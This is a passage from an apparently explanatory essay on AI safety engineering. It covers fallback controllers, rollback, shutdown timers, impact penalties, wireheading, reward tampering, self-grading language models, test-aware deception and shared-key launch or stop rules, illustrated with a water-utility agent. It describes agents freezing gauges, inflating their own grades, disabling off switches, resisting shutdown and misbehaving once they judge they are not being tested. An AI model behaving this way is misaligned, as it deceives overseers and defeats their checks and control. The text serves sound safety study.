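Engineers first define the allowed states, in which nothing unacceptable has happened yet. The recoverable region consists of the allowed states from which the simple controller would keep the system within the allowed states if it took over from then on. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the switch as acting at the edge of this region.

A car heading for a wall shows why the region has to be smaller than the allowed set. Suppose the car is d metres away, moving at v metres per second, and its brakes can take a metres per second off its speed every second. It can stop in time only if

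v² ≤ 2 × a × d.

If a is 8 and d is 25, the highest recoverable speed is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. At 30 metres per second, the car can no longer brake in time to avoid a collision, even though it has not hit anything yet.

More complicated systems rarely have such a simple formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe two main approaches, which designers can combine. One is to calculate the region in advance, often by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls while the simple controller is running, as energy falls in a pendulum with friction. If every state below some value of this quantity is allowed, all those states are recoverable. The calculated region is usually smaller than the true one, and the calculation can become intractable for systems with many variables.

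The other approach is to simulate the fallback while the system runs. Before accepting a command, a computer simulates where it would lead and what would happen if the simple controller then took over. It accepts the command only if the simulated path stays within the allowed states and ends in a safe one, such as a car being parked or an aircraft circling. Errors in the model matter more as the simulated path gets longer.

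These checks can replace proof that the fallback is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Such a system can keep the last recovery plan that passed the check and follow it if the fallback fails to produce a new one.

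### When the water company must switch

Suppose the company's simple controller is a fixed pumping schedule that takes two hours to restore the tank levels, and staff need one hour to respond to an alarm and start it. To be safe, the company assumes that for those three hours customers draw water at the daytime rate of about 583 cubic metres an hour and no useful refilling happens.

On the first day of the gauge-freezing plan, about eight and a half hours after dawn, the tanks hold 3,500 cubic metres, enough for six hours. The switch must act while at least three hours' supply remains, which is 1,750 cubic metres or 17.5% of capacity. If it acts only when two hours' supply remains, the region could be without water for an hour.

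The switch also needs a margin for slow detection. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to calculate it, which is to multiply the fastest rate of change by the time between checks. If the company checks the level every half hour, the margin is about 292 cubic metres, which raises the threshold to just over 20%. The tanks reach this level about an hour before dusk, almost a day before they would run dry.

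| Arrangement, with half-hourly checks | Supply needed | Threshold on an ordinary day | Threshold in a heatwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule starts automatically | 2.5 hours | 15% | 21% |
| Staff respond in one hour | 3.5 hours | 20% | 29% |
| Staff respond in three hours | 5.5 hours | 32% | 46% |

The readings must come from a sensor that the agent cannot freeze.

A cautious threshold also has drawbacks. If the company wanted to protect its 40% minimum level, not just keep the tanks from emptying, the threshold would rise to about 60%. The harmless mild schedule lets the tanks fall to 45% by dusk, so it would trip the switch every afternoon. Operators might then disconnect the switch. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing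 collisions, and aimed for it to act within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

The company must also decide when the agent gets control back. If the agent regains it as soon as the level recovers, it can drain the tanks again. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, which keep the fallback in control until a separate condition holds. Here, the condition should be that a person has found out why the level fell.

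### Estimating the region for AI agents

When nobody can calculate the recoverable region, an agent can try to learn it. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do a task and one to return everything to its starting state. Before each action, the reset policy estimated how likely it was to manage a reset afterwards. If the estimate was too low, the reset policy blocked the action and took over.

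In a small grid world, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets needed by 78%. In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the method eventually matched ordinary training with half as many manual resets. Some resets were still necessary because the estimates can be wrong, especially in unfamiliar states. Eysenbach and colleagues trained several estimators so that disagreement among them could serve as a warning, but this doesn't give the guarantee that a calculated region does.

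Agents that work with software present a similar difficulty. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that examines each change an AI agent tries to make to cloud infrastructure. The gate resembles a Simplex switch, but its safety judgement is probabilistic and depends on good calibration. *GURU* (2026) stays closer to Simplex by pairing learned agents with validated solvers and using a rules engine to choose between them. This works only for tasks that a validated solver can do.

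### Going back to an earlier version

If a new version of a model misbehaves, its developer can restore the previous one, and one US bill could require this. Reverting makes sense when the update introduced the fault. The Boeing 777 is a partial precedent because its backup flight controller is based on the 747's control laws. Those laws had been used for over 25 years and came from a separate design, whereas the previous version of an AI model may be only a month old and share much of its design with the new one.

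Suppose the water company retrains its agent every month, and the June version starts freezing the gauges. The May version had the same reward, the same gauges and the same maintenance command. It may have behaved well only because its search was weaker, in which case more training or a longer run could lead it to freeze the gauges too. Reverting to the May version gives the company time to disable the command, but doesn't fix the fault.

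Nuclear engineers share this concern. *GURU* cites operating experience in which the main common-cause concern was software faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence was to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors. A fixed pumping schedule meets this standard better than an earlier version of the agent does.

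Restoring a model's earlier weights may also leave its stored memory unchanged. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest of the operations it tracked. Such agents can store skills for later use. If the June version had stored a money-saving routine that freezes the gauges, the restored May version might find and run it.

### Undoing what an agent has done

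Replacing an agent's weights or clearing its memory does not undo its physical effects, such as an emptied tank. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which developers can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the outside world, which they can reverse only in part. Several recent systems try to handle both. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together, while keeping information from the failed attempt. STRATUS, which *POLAR* (2026) reviews, has an "undo agent" that keeps a list of executed actions so that it can reverse them.

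Some designs let the agent decide when to revert. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that an agent can call when its approach isn't working. The tool helps with honest mistakes, but the water agent would have no reason to call it, since its score is excellent.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

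1. Someone has a complete record of that state.
2. The person or system responsible can already write it back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

They sort the tools that agents use into five classes, from R0 for reading information to R4 for effects such as sending content to outsiders. In their draft list of 536 tools, 203 do more than read, and 115 of those are in R4. These labels are provisional. One author reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with 75. For 67 of the other 73, the author chose a more cautious rating than the draft.

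Their experiments also show that a successful rollback can do damage. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed both the agent's edit and a colleague's later work. Deleting a database table that the agent had created returned the database to exactly how it had looked at the start, but erased a row that someone else had added to the table. Merging the changes preserved later work if it was in a separate paragraph, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

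Irreversible actions should therefore require human approval beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see when their approval gate would have required it. The gate would have done so in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. A simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have required approval in 18. The gate did better only because it treats web visits as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. The replay could not show whether people would have refused the harmful actions.

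The water company can easily refill a tank, but it cannot undo the hour a clinic spent without water. The false contamination warning in the heatwave example would belong in R4, because the company can withdraw it but customers have already read it.

### Permission that runs out

A timer limits how much an agent can do before someone looks at the results. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, David Dalrymple proposes a shutdown timer in place of a shutdown button. The agent stops after a fixed term and restarts only if people renew its permission.

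The reward can support this by penalising overruns more than the agent could gain from them, much like the penalty Melo and colleagues suggested, which rises the longer the agent runs. Because the stop comes at a fixed time, the agent has no operator to persuade or button to protect, though it may still resist anyone who tries to stop it early. Dalrymple adds that a short term makes gathering power less worthwhile, because the agent has to benefit from it before time runs out.

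The length of the term depends on how quickly things can go wrong. At dawn, with the tanks at 85%, the company has about 14.5 hours' supply. If its only safeguard is a person who reads the real level at each renewal, the next reading must come within about 11.5 hours, while three hours' supply remains, so a one-day term would be too long.

A short term also weakens the agent's incentive to prevent problems that arise after the term ends. If its term ends at dusk, the gauge-freezing plan leaves the tanks at 15%, and the shortage comes in the next term. The company should base part of the score on the actual state of the tanks at handover. It still needs a fallback for gaps between terms and for when nobody renews the agent's term.

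### Penalties for closing off options

A designer can also give the agent a reason to avoid irreversible changes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their method attainable utility preservation. The agent receives a set of extra goals, which can be random, and loses reward for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

adjusted reward = R − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(nothing)

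R is the ordinary reward. Qᵢ(action) is the total reward the agent could collect on extra goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Qᵢ(nothing) is the same total if the agent did nothing for one step instead of taking the action. The sums run over all the extra goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two extra goals. After doing nothing, the agent could score 30 on one and 10 on the other. After breaking a machine, it could score 30 and 2. The change is 8 out of 40, or 0.2. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, the agent's penalty for breaking the machine is about 0.13.

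Random goals can work because a broken machine hinders many goals at once, probably including the one the designers should have specified. In one test, five random goals were enough.

Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small grid worlds, each with a side effect to avoid. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome.

| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Full method | Compared with the starting state | Compared with never having acted | Penalised only for losses |
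|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bumping into a person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disabling the off switch | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Saving a vase, then letting it break | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blocking a pallet that was already moving | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The penalty covers gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve, because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that disables the switch can achieve more than one that has been switched off.

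Even the formula above can fail to capture this, because it covers only one step ahead. Suppose the single extra goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the difference is only 1. If the agent looks far enough ahead to see that continued inaction leads to shutdown, the difference is about 250. The agent that passed all five tests looked nine steps ahead using a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without a model left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it never reached the goal in any of the other tasks that had a goal.

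Real water networks can't be modelled perfectly, and doing nothing is the wrong baseline for them. If the pumps are off by default, the tanks drain, so ordinary pumping changes what the agent could achieve and is penalised. It would make more sense to compare each action with the fixed schedule. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) would allow this because it defines the penalty relative to a designated baseline action. It also adjusts λ during use to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. But the method only gives the agent an incentive and can't override it as a Simplex switch can.

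### When nothing safe can take over

A fallback that worked at installation may later become inadequate. Suppose demand grows to 11,000 cubic metres a day. The agent pumps more to meet it, but the fixed schedule still delivers only 10,000. If the schedule takes over, the tanks lose 10% of their capacity each day and run dry within about a week. Strictly speaking, no state is now recoverable, although nothing looks wrong while the agent is running. The company should recalculate which states are recoverable whenever demand or equipment changes.

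CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails. In the water example, if their response time rises from one hour to three, the threshold has to rise from 20% to 32% to stay safe. The agencies recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as independent sensors. Running the fixed schedule for a day each month would keep staff in practice and test the fallback while the tanks are full.

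Nobody can write a simple, verified controller that negotiates contracts or designs experiments, so the fallback for such work is to hand it to a person or pause it. That is acceptable if the work can wait. If it can't, and no person could take over in time, the agent should not have sole control of it.

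## Keeping the goal tied to the physical world

A fallback controller can refill the tanks, but the water agent still has an incentive to drain them because it scores well whenever the gauges show good readings. Designers impose three separate physical grounding requirements to remove that incentive.

- **Reference:** the goal must concern something in the world, such as the water in the tanks, and not a signal inside the system.
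- **Measurement:** a result counts only after a physical measurement has confirmed it.
- **Embodiment:** the system must have a body, or at least depend on limited physical resources.

A system can meet one demand but not the others. For example, an agent may have a goal about real water even though nobody checks its work, while a robot with arms and wheels may have a goal that concerns only a number in its own memory.

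Informal proposals often conflate the three. One draft, which a forum rejected under its rule against machine-written posts, would have the processor itself prevent a simulated person from being treated as a real one. Like many proposals of this kind, it doesn't explain how a processor could identify which of its numbers represented a person.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an ideal learning agent would do if it could edit its own observations. Their agents are variants of AIXI, the mathematical ideal that Martin and colleagues later used to study death. Everything such an agent observes first passes through a "delusion box". With each action, the agent can send the box a program that rewrites the observations. The water agent's maintenance command is a crude version of this box.

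Ring and Orseau compared four agents with different aims. The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which arrives as part of its observations, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If honest work earns r on average, the agent switches to the box at the latest when it puts the probability of the box above

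1 ÷ (2 − r).

For r = 0.8 this is about 83%, and exploring can bring the agent's estimate as close to 100% as it needs.

The goal-seeking agent aims for observations that show it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If the box would let it fake those observations in one step, while actually reaching the goal would take five, a 1 in 16 chance that the box exists is enough to make faking the better plan.

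The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it sets the box to produce a predictable sequence and shuts out the real world, which it might fail to predict.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent stays out of the box, except perhaps for an occasional visit. It values observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible, and it can't learn much from a box running the agent's own program. It still isn't a good model for the water company, since it might empty a tank to find out what happens.

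Ring and Orseau support most of these results with arguments, not rigorous proofs. They explain that three of the agents enter the box because they optimise an inner quantity, not the state of the environment for its own sake.

### Scoring the world instead of the view

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes a two-step repair. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates its utility from the state of that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He infers from the silence that they are resting in the kitchen, and he is satisfied because of that belief rather than anything he sees.

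He tries the idea in a tiny artificial world with three yes-or-no variables. They follow a fixed rule, except that one of them takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent observes two of the variables and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations.

An agent that keeps watching can work out the unseen variable every time. With Hibbard's numbers, an agent that had been overwriting its observations for 100 steps would guess the variable correctly only about 66% of the time, because random errors would have built up that it had not seen. The agent needs accurate estimates to score well, so it does not overwrite its observations.

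Hibbard points out a gap in this argument. In a world without randomness, an agent that has learned the rules can predict everything, so it loses nothing by blinding itself. He supports the method with two worked examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

The more demanding assumption is that the agent's model will contain something that fits the designer's description of the goal. The designer has to write that description before the agent has learned anything, and the agent later searches its model for a match. In Hibbard's example, the goal is that a man called John Smith should be healthy. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

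A wrong match could do more harm. Suppose the water agent learns from years of records in which the reported level always equals the real one. Those records don't train it to distinguish the two, so it may learn "tank level" as the gauge reading and treat freezing the gauges as a way to keep the tanks full. To prevent this, the company would have to train the agent on cases in which a gauge fails and the reported level differs from the real one.

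Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, notes that even a goal correctly matched to the physical world may stop making sense when the agent revises its basic picture of that world. A clever agent might make such a revision on purpose, to disable part of its reward mechanism.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard responds to the worry about inaccurate models by arguing that such models cause simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. This is a fair point about models that make bad predictions, but the water agent's model could predict every gauge reading perfectly and still be wrong about the water. Nobody in the control room would notice until the taps ran dry.

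### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent that can edit its own code can also get a high score by rewriting the part that awards it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists three kinds of reward tampering: rewriting the reward function, influencing the people whose feedback trains it, and manipulating its inputs.

The survey illustrates the problem with a small world in which an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses reward for pushing rocks there. One tile changes the reward function. Suppose a diamond is worth 1 and a rock −1, and stepping on the tile makes every rock worth 10. The agent has time either to deliver four diamonds or to visit the tile and deliver three rocks.

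If the agent scores each delivery by the reward function in force at that moment, the rocks earn 30 and the diamonds 4. If it scores both plans by its current reward function, the rocks earn −3, so the agent stays off the tile. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses this fix and several others using causal diagrams. According to the survey, the fixes work by removing causal links that would give the agent a reason to tamper.

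Hibbard describes the same reasoning in himself. He avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he judges that future by his current values.

For this repair to work, the agent's model must be able to predict how its reward function might change, and must describe the future in terms that the present function can score. Even then, the repair protects only the function, not its inputs. A water agent with this repair alone would still freeze its gauges, because doing so leaves the function unchanged. The function would also have to score the water in the agent's model, as Hibbard proposes.

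This repair can make an agent harder to correct. If the agent judges every future by its current goal, it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, including designers who have found a mistake in it. Designers can avoid this by making the agent plan as if its goal will never change, which removes its reason to protect the goal. Such an agent may start projects that it abandons halfway when somebody changes the goal.

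### Treating reward as evidence

Hibbard's method requires someone to write the goal down, and designers turned to proxies because that is hard to do. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep using rewards, which people can give without defining what they want. In their scheme, a reward is evidence about a goal the agent does not know, much as a teacher's marks are evidence of what the teacher is looking for.

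This is not enough on its own, as their chess example shows. A program assigns a probability of two-thirds to a loss being worth −1 to its owner and one-third to a loss being worth +1. It can steer towards a loss or towards a neutral position, which is worth 0 either way. It deliberately loses and rigs its sensor to report a reward of +1. Only an owner who liked losses would give +1 for one, so the program infers from the evidence it faked that it has done exactly what its owner wanted.

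Everitt and Hutter therefore add a test that every action must pass. For each state that it might reach, the agent makes two predictions. One is the reward it expects to observe there. The other is the reward that the state would deserve, given the agent's present beliefs about the goal. When the sensors are honest, the two agree. After a loss with a rigged sensor, the agent is certain to observe +1, but it gives only a one-third chance that the loss deserves +1, so the test rules the action out. An honest loss is worth

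(2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3,

and the program prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this restriction chooses as if it were maximising its present best guess at the true goal, and that the observed reward no longer appears in the calculation. The agent can still learn, which they compare with looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is any milk, but seeing some should. The forbidden actions are like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you look.

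The main advantage of this approach is that designers do not have to list which actions count as tampering. In a toy simulation with 20 states, 15 of them with a corrupted reward signal, an ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state with the maximum reported reward. The restricted agent took only permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with uncorrupted signals.

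The proof covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward, so it does not cover a water agent that sends commands all day. Designers also need some situations where they are sure the sensors are accurate, so that they can make the two predictions agree. Everitt and Hutter accept that some delusions could pass the test by accident, although the agent would gain nothing by choosing them.

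| Repair | What the agent scores | What its model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based utility | The state of the world in its model | Tanks and gauges as separate things, with the goal attached to the tanks |
| Present reward function | Future events, by today's reward function | How its goal might change, and futures that today's function can score |
| Value reinforcement learning | Its best present guess at the true goal | The reward each state would earn if the sensors were honest |

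All three repairs assume an agent that plans with an explicit model that its designers can query. A language model has no separate goal and world model that developers could modify in this way, so they need to know how it behaves when training gives it access to the reward.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They start from the result that if tampering always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most r, then tampering is better by at least 1 − r, however far ahead the agent looks.

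They trained the models on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An automatic measure scored each summary by how many words and phrases it shared with a reference summary. Each task had three training conditions, and each run lasted 500 rounds.

- The reward was the external score.
- The model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
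- The model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries and received that grade as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the actual score stayed at about 0.05. With external scoring, the reward and the actual score were both about 0.20.

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average real score. In the self-reward condition, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Some of the inflation on summaries was ordinary overconfidence, because models whose grades had no effect still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. Models whose grades had no effect showed little or no inflation on the film reviews and the arithmetic, where the right answer is clear.

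Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so decent work is no proof of honest grading.

The researchers had given the models control over their own reward, and giving a high grade takes no skill. The experiment is good evidence that training will exploit this kind of control within a few hundred rounds, but it can't show whether a larger model would seek control it hadn't been given. Keeping a model's grades out of its own reward is an easy precaution either way. Africa and Ting warn that it may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, since grades also influence whether people trust the model and deploy it.

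### Checking results by physical measurement

An outside grader helps only if it measures the right thing. Suppose that instead of using its gauges, the water company scores the agent with a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real network. The twin calculates the tank levels from the pump commands and the customers' meters, so the agent no longer gains anything by freezing the gauges.

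But the pumps are worn. At low speed they use less electricity and deliver only 90% of the flow the twin calculates. An agent searching for cheap schedules will run them slowly all the time. The tanks stay within their band in the twin, while the water level in the real tanks falls by 10% of capacity every day. Starting from the mild schedule's evening low of 45%, the real tanks run dry on the fifth day.

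Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap. Optimising against a simulator is another case of Goodhart's law, with the simulator as the proxy. A planner who considers only a few ordinary schedules may never encounter the twin's worst errors, but an optimiser that compares thousands of schedules by their simulated cost will tend to pick those whose real cost the twin underestimates most.

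A float gauge is a ball that rides on the water and moves a pointer. It has no maintenance mode, and the company can keep it off the agent's network. If a separate recorder compares the gauge's reading with the twin's every hour and raises an alarm when they differ by more than 5% of the tanks' capacity, the worn pumps will trigger the alarm within a day.

Agents can game physical measurements too. Africa and Ting cite a simulated robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that it seemed to have grasped the object. The same trick could fool a real camera. If the company stores its water in five equal tanks and only one has a float, the agent can keep that tank full and let the other four drain. A float also doesn't measure whether the water is fit to drink.

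Unpredictable checks make this harder. Suppose the agent falsifies its results on 5% of days, and an inspector measures every tank by hand on days chosen at random. The chance that at least one of n visits falls on a falsified day is

1 − 0.95^n,

which is about 79% for 30 visits and 95% for 59. The company could withhold part of the agent's reward until the inspector has reported.

Some goals, such as proving a theorem or writing accounting software, involve no physical quantity to measure, so a formal check or an audit works better. Other goals have physical results that arrive too late. An agent choosing molecules this week can't be guided by a drug's effect after ten years, so the designer has to rely on a proxy that can be measured sooner.

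Simulation should still come first wherever a real trial could do irreversible damage. The company could let the agent practise on the twin, then run one real tank with a float gauge and a reserve supply, and only then run the network.

### Does a system need a body?

Researchers who advocate embodiment mostly want more capable or more useful AI. *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl) describes embodied AI as the next fundamental step towards artificial general intelligence. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) proposes that the field adopt the "enactive" view of perception, in which an agent perceives by acting and by understanding how its actions shape what it experiences. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) sets a research agenda for agents that learn out of curiosity, under physical and computational limits.

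The argument that embodiment makes AI safer comes from more informal work. *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, a forum post framed as a thought experiment, proposes that a body limits both how much a mind can experience and how fast it can act. A person who wants to move a cup has to send nerve signals, contract muscles and overcome the cup's inertia. The post suggests that an intelligence spread across a network might act without such steps to slow it down. It treats embodiment as a matter of degree and recommends that developers reconsider the drive towards systems with no particular location, without calling for every AI to be put in a humanoid robot.

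The "enactive floor" is a more technical proposal from a Towards Data Science article, which the news aggregator daily.dev summarises. The article attributes both hallucination and resistance to correction to an "Inversion Error", in which developers have given AI enormous skill with language, mathematics and code without the physical understanding that human thought depends on. Its remedies include training AI in physical cause and effect before symbols, and requiring agents always to keep a workable path back to an earlier state.

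*Designing for Structural AI Failure*, a position paper in the same research programme, describes "reinforcement learning from physical feedback", which would build physical constraints into a neural network instead of correcting its outputs afterwards. The paper reports that three leading multimodal systems scored a combined 4 out of 30 on its own test of physical grounding.

There is a reasonable case for these proposals. A system with a body is in a particular place, so people can find it and cut its power. It acts only as fast as its motors and valves, so they have time to notice a problem. And a system that has learned by handling physical things should understand that freezing a tank's gauge doesn't keep water in the tank.

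The water agent already has a body of sorts. It senses through gauges, acts through pumps, pays for its energy, and takes hours to empty a tank. It still freezes the gauges, because having a body does not determine what its score depends on. A body can even create opportunities for self-delusion. Ring and Orseau studied the delusion box because any real-world agent would probably control much of its immediate surroundings, including its own inputs.

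Physical understanding doesn't give an agent the right goal either. An agent that knew nothing about tanks could find the gauge trick only by chance, but one that understood them could work out how long the trick would last. The enactive floor could still be useful alongside Hibbard's repair, which needs a model that distinguishes the water in the tank from the gauge reading.

The claim that hallucination and resistance to correction have a single cause fits poorly with the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, in which a clear instruction nearly eliminated o3's resistance without changing the model's grasp of physics. The score of 4 out of 30 doesn't support the claim, because it measures physical coherence rather than safety. Better evidence would come from training two otherwise similar systems, one with physical feedback and one without, and testing which is easier to correct.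 Recoverable regions and penalties for closing off options are more developed counterparts of the requirement to keep a path back.

The argument from place and speed is the strongest part of the case, but it depends more on confinement than on having a body. A robot with a network connection can send messages as fast as any other computer, and a thousand robots running the same model can make the same mistake on the same day. A program in a locked data centre with a separate power switch has no body, but it is also in one place and people can stop it.

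Energy constrains an AI system because every computation needs electricity that someone has to deliver. Controlling the supply gives people a way to stop the system, and capping it limits how much the system can do, but neither changes the system's goal.

### Grounding removes the wireheading exit

Turchin's wireheading bomb, the offer of maximum reward to a dangerous system, works only if the system accepts a reward that corresponds to nothing in the world. A designer who ties the agent's goal to the physical world therefore loses this way of stopping it.

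Yampolskiy describes something like a wireheading halt in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. Eurisko could change its own goals, and on some mornings Lenat found it in a state he called "dead". During the night, it had changed its rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it then avoided errors by doing nothing. Lenat solved his problems with Eurisko by moving the code for its goals to where the program could not modify it, which kept the program working but removed an accidental off switch.

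Eurisko did not try to protect its idle state, but a more capable agent might. Ring and Orseau extended their model so that the environment could alter an agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. They argue that, in a simplified case with a delusion box, the best possible reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. It can give itself maximum reward as long as its code stays intact, so it only has to protect its code. Because it needs to fake only the reward, it can still watch the world for threats.

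The goal-seeking agent has to fake more of what it sees and would be partly blind inside the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then enter the box.

Designers therefore lose little by giving up this exit. It might halt a weak system, but people could switch that off anyway, and a strong system would have a reason to defend its supply of reward. A power switch or a fallback controller can stop a grounded agent without relying on its reward. A grounded agent can also have the goal of shutting down, because that goal concerns the state of a real machine.

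An agent that judges plans by its present reward function has a reason to prevent any change to that function that it foresees. This is a problem for designers who hope to keep both safeguards by grounding the agent for everyday use and switching it to an easily faked reward in an emergency.

### Grounding and tests in simulation

Grounding also conflicts with older advice to keep a powerful system inside a simulation until people have reason to trust it. Jacob Cannell's 2022 "simbox" proposal is a detailed version of that advice. Developers would raise and test AI agents in a closed simulated world without letting them know it was simulated.

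Yampolskiy warns against confusing this kind of confinement with the delusion box. An agent enters a delusion box by choice, to fool its reward function, while people put an agent into a simulated world to protect themselves. But developers can learn an agent's real aims from a simbox only if the agent acts as though simulated events matter.

Hibbard's repair works against testing in a simbox. He writes that watching a film updates his model of make-believe worlds, not his model of the real one. An agent that drew the same distinction in a simbox would conclude that the simulated tanks were not the ones it cared about. It might neglect them, or look after them only so that people would release it. In either case, its behaviour in the test would be a poor guide to its behaviour outside.

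Designers could define the goal as keeping water in whichever tanks the agent's pumps supply, so that simulated tanks count during a simulation. That would give an honest agent a reason to try hard in the test, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest one from acting deceptively.

Africa and Ting note that frontier language models are getting better at recognising when someone is evaluating them. Suppose an agent with bad aims would gain 10 by misbehaving in real use and lose 90 by misbehaving in a test, because nobody would then deploy it. It will behave as long as it thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being in a test. If it recognises real use well enough to lower that chance to 1%, it will misbehave, because the expected gain is 9.9 and the expected loss is only 0.9.

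Tests keep the agent uncertain about whether it is being tested only if they closely resemble real use. The water company's twin would be easy to recognise if it kept replaying the same week of demand. It could also fail as a test if nobody included the gauges' maintenance mode in the simulation. The agent could not then freeze the gauges there, so a month of perfect scores would not show whether it would freeze them on the real network.

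Failures in simulation are still useful because they expose faults before anyone gets hurt. If the agent passes, the company should move it only as far as the single real tank, with a float gauge and a refill controller that the agent cannot reach.

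## How many people should have to agree to a launch or a stop

Someone at the water company has to decide when the agent is ready to move from the simulation to a real tank, and later to the whole network, and someone has to be able to halt it. A single person with both powers could make a mistake, take a bribe or be asleep when needed. Many proposals therefore divide the powers among several people with a k-of-n rule, under which at least k of the n key-holders must agree to a launch or a halt. Cryptography can enforce this rule by splitting a key into shares, but someone still has to choose k.

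### The arithmetic of shared keys

If each of n holders makes a certain error with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them make it is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. Take five holders, each of whom would wrongly approve a launch with probability 0.1. If three must agree, the chance of a wrongful launch is

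10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

If any one of them can launch the system alone, the chance is 41%. If all five must agree, it is 0.001%.

The main worry with a stop is that the holders don't act when they should, perhaps because they are on a plane or have lost their password. Suppose each of five holders independently has a 10% chance of being unable to act. A stop that needs all five would fail 41% of the time, while one that any holder can order would fail only if all five were unable to act.

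| Keys needed, out of five | Chance of a wrongful launch | Chance that a necessary stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Starting the system should therefore require many keys, and halting it should require few. If both decisions require three keys out of five, a bad launch and a failed stop are each about 860 times as likely as they would be under the best rule for that decision. Restarting after a stop should count as a launch, because otherwise one person who disagreed with the stop could undo it.

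### What it costs to let anyone stop the system

If any one holder can halt the agent, one holder's mistake is enough to halt it. When the data look odd and each of the five holders has an independent 10% chance of overreacting, the chance of an unnecessary stop is 41%.

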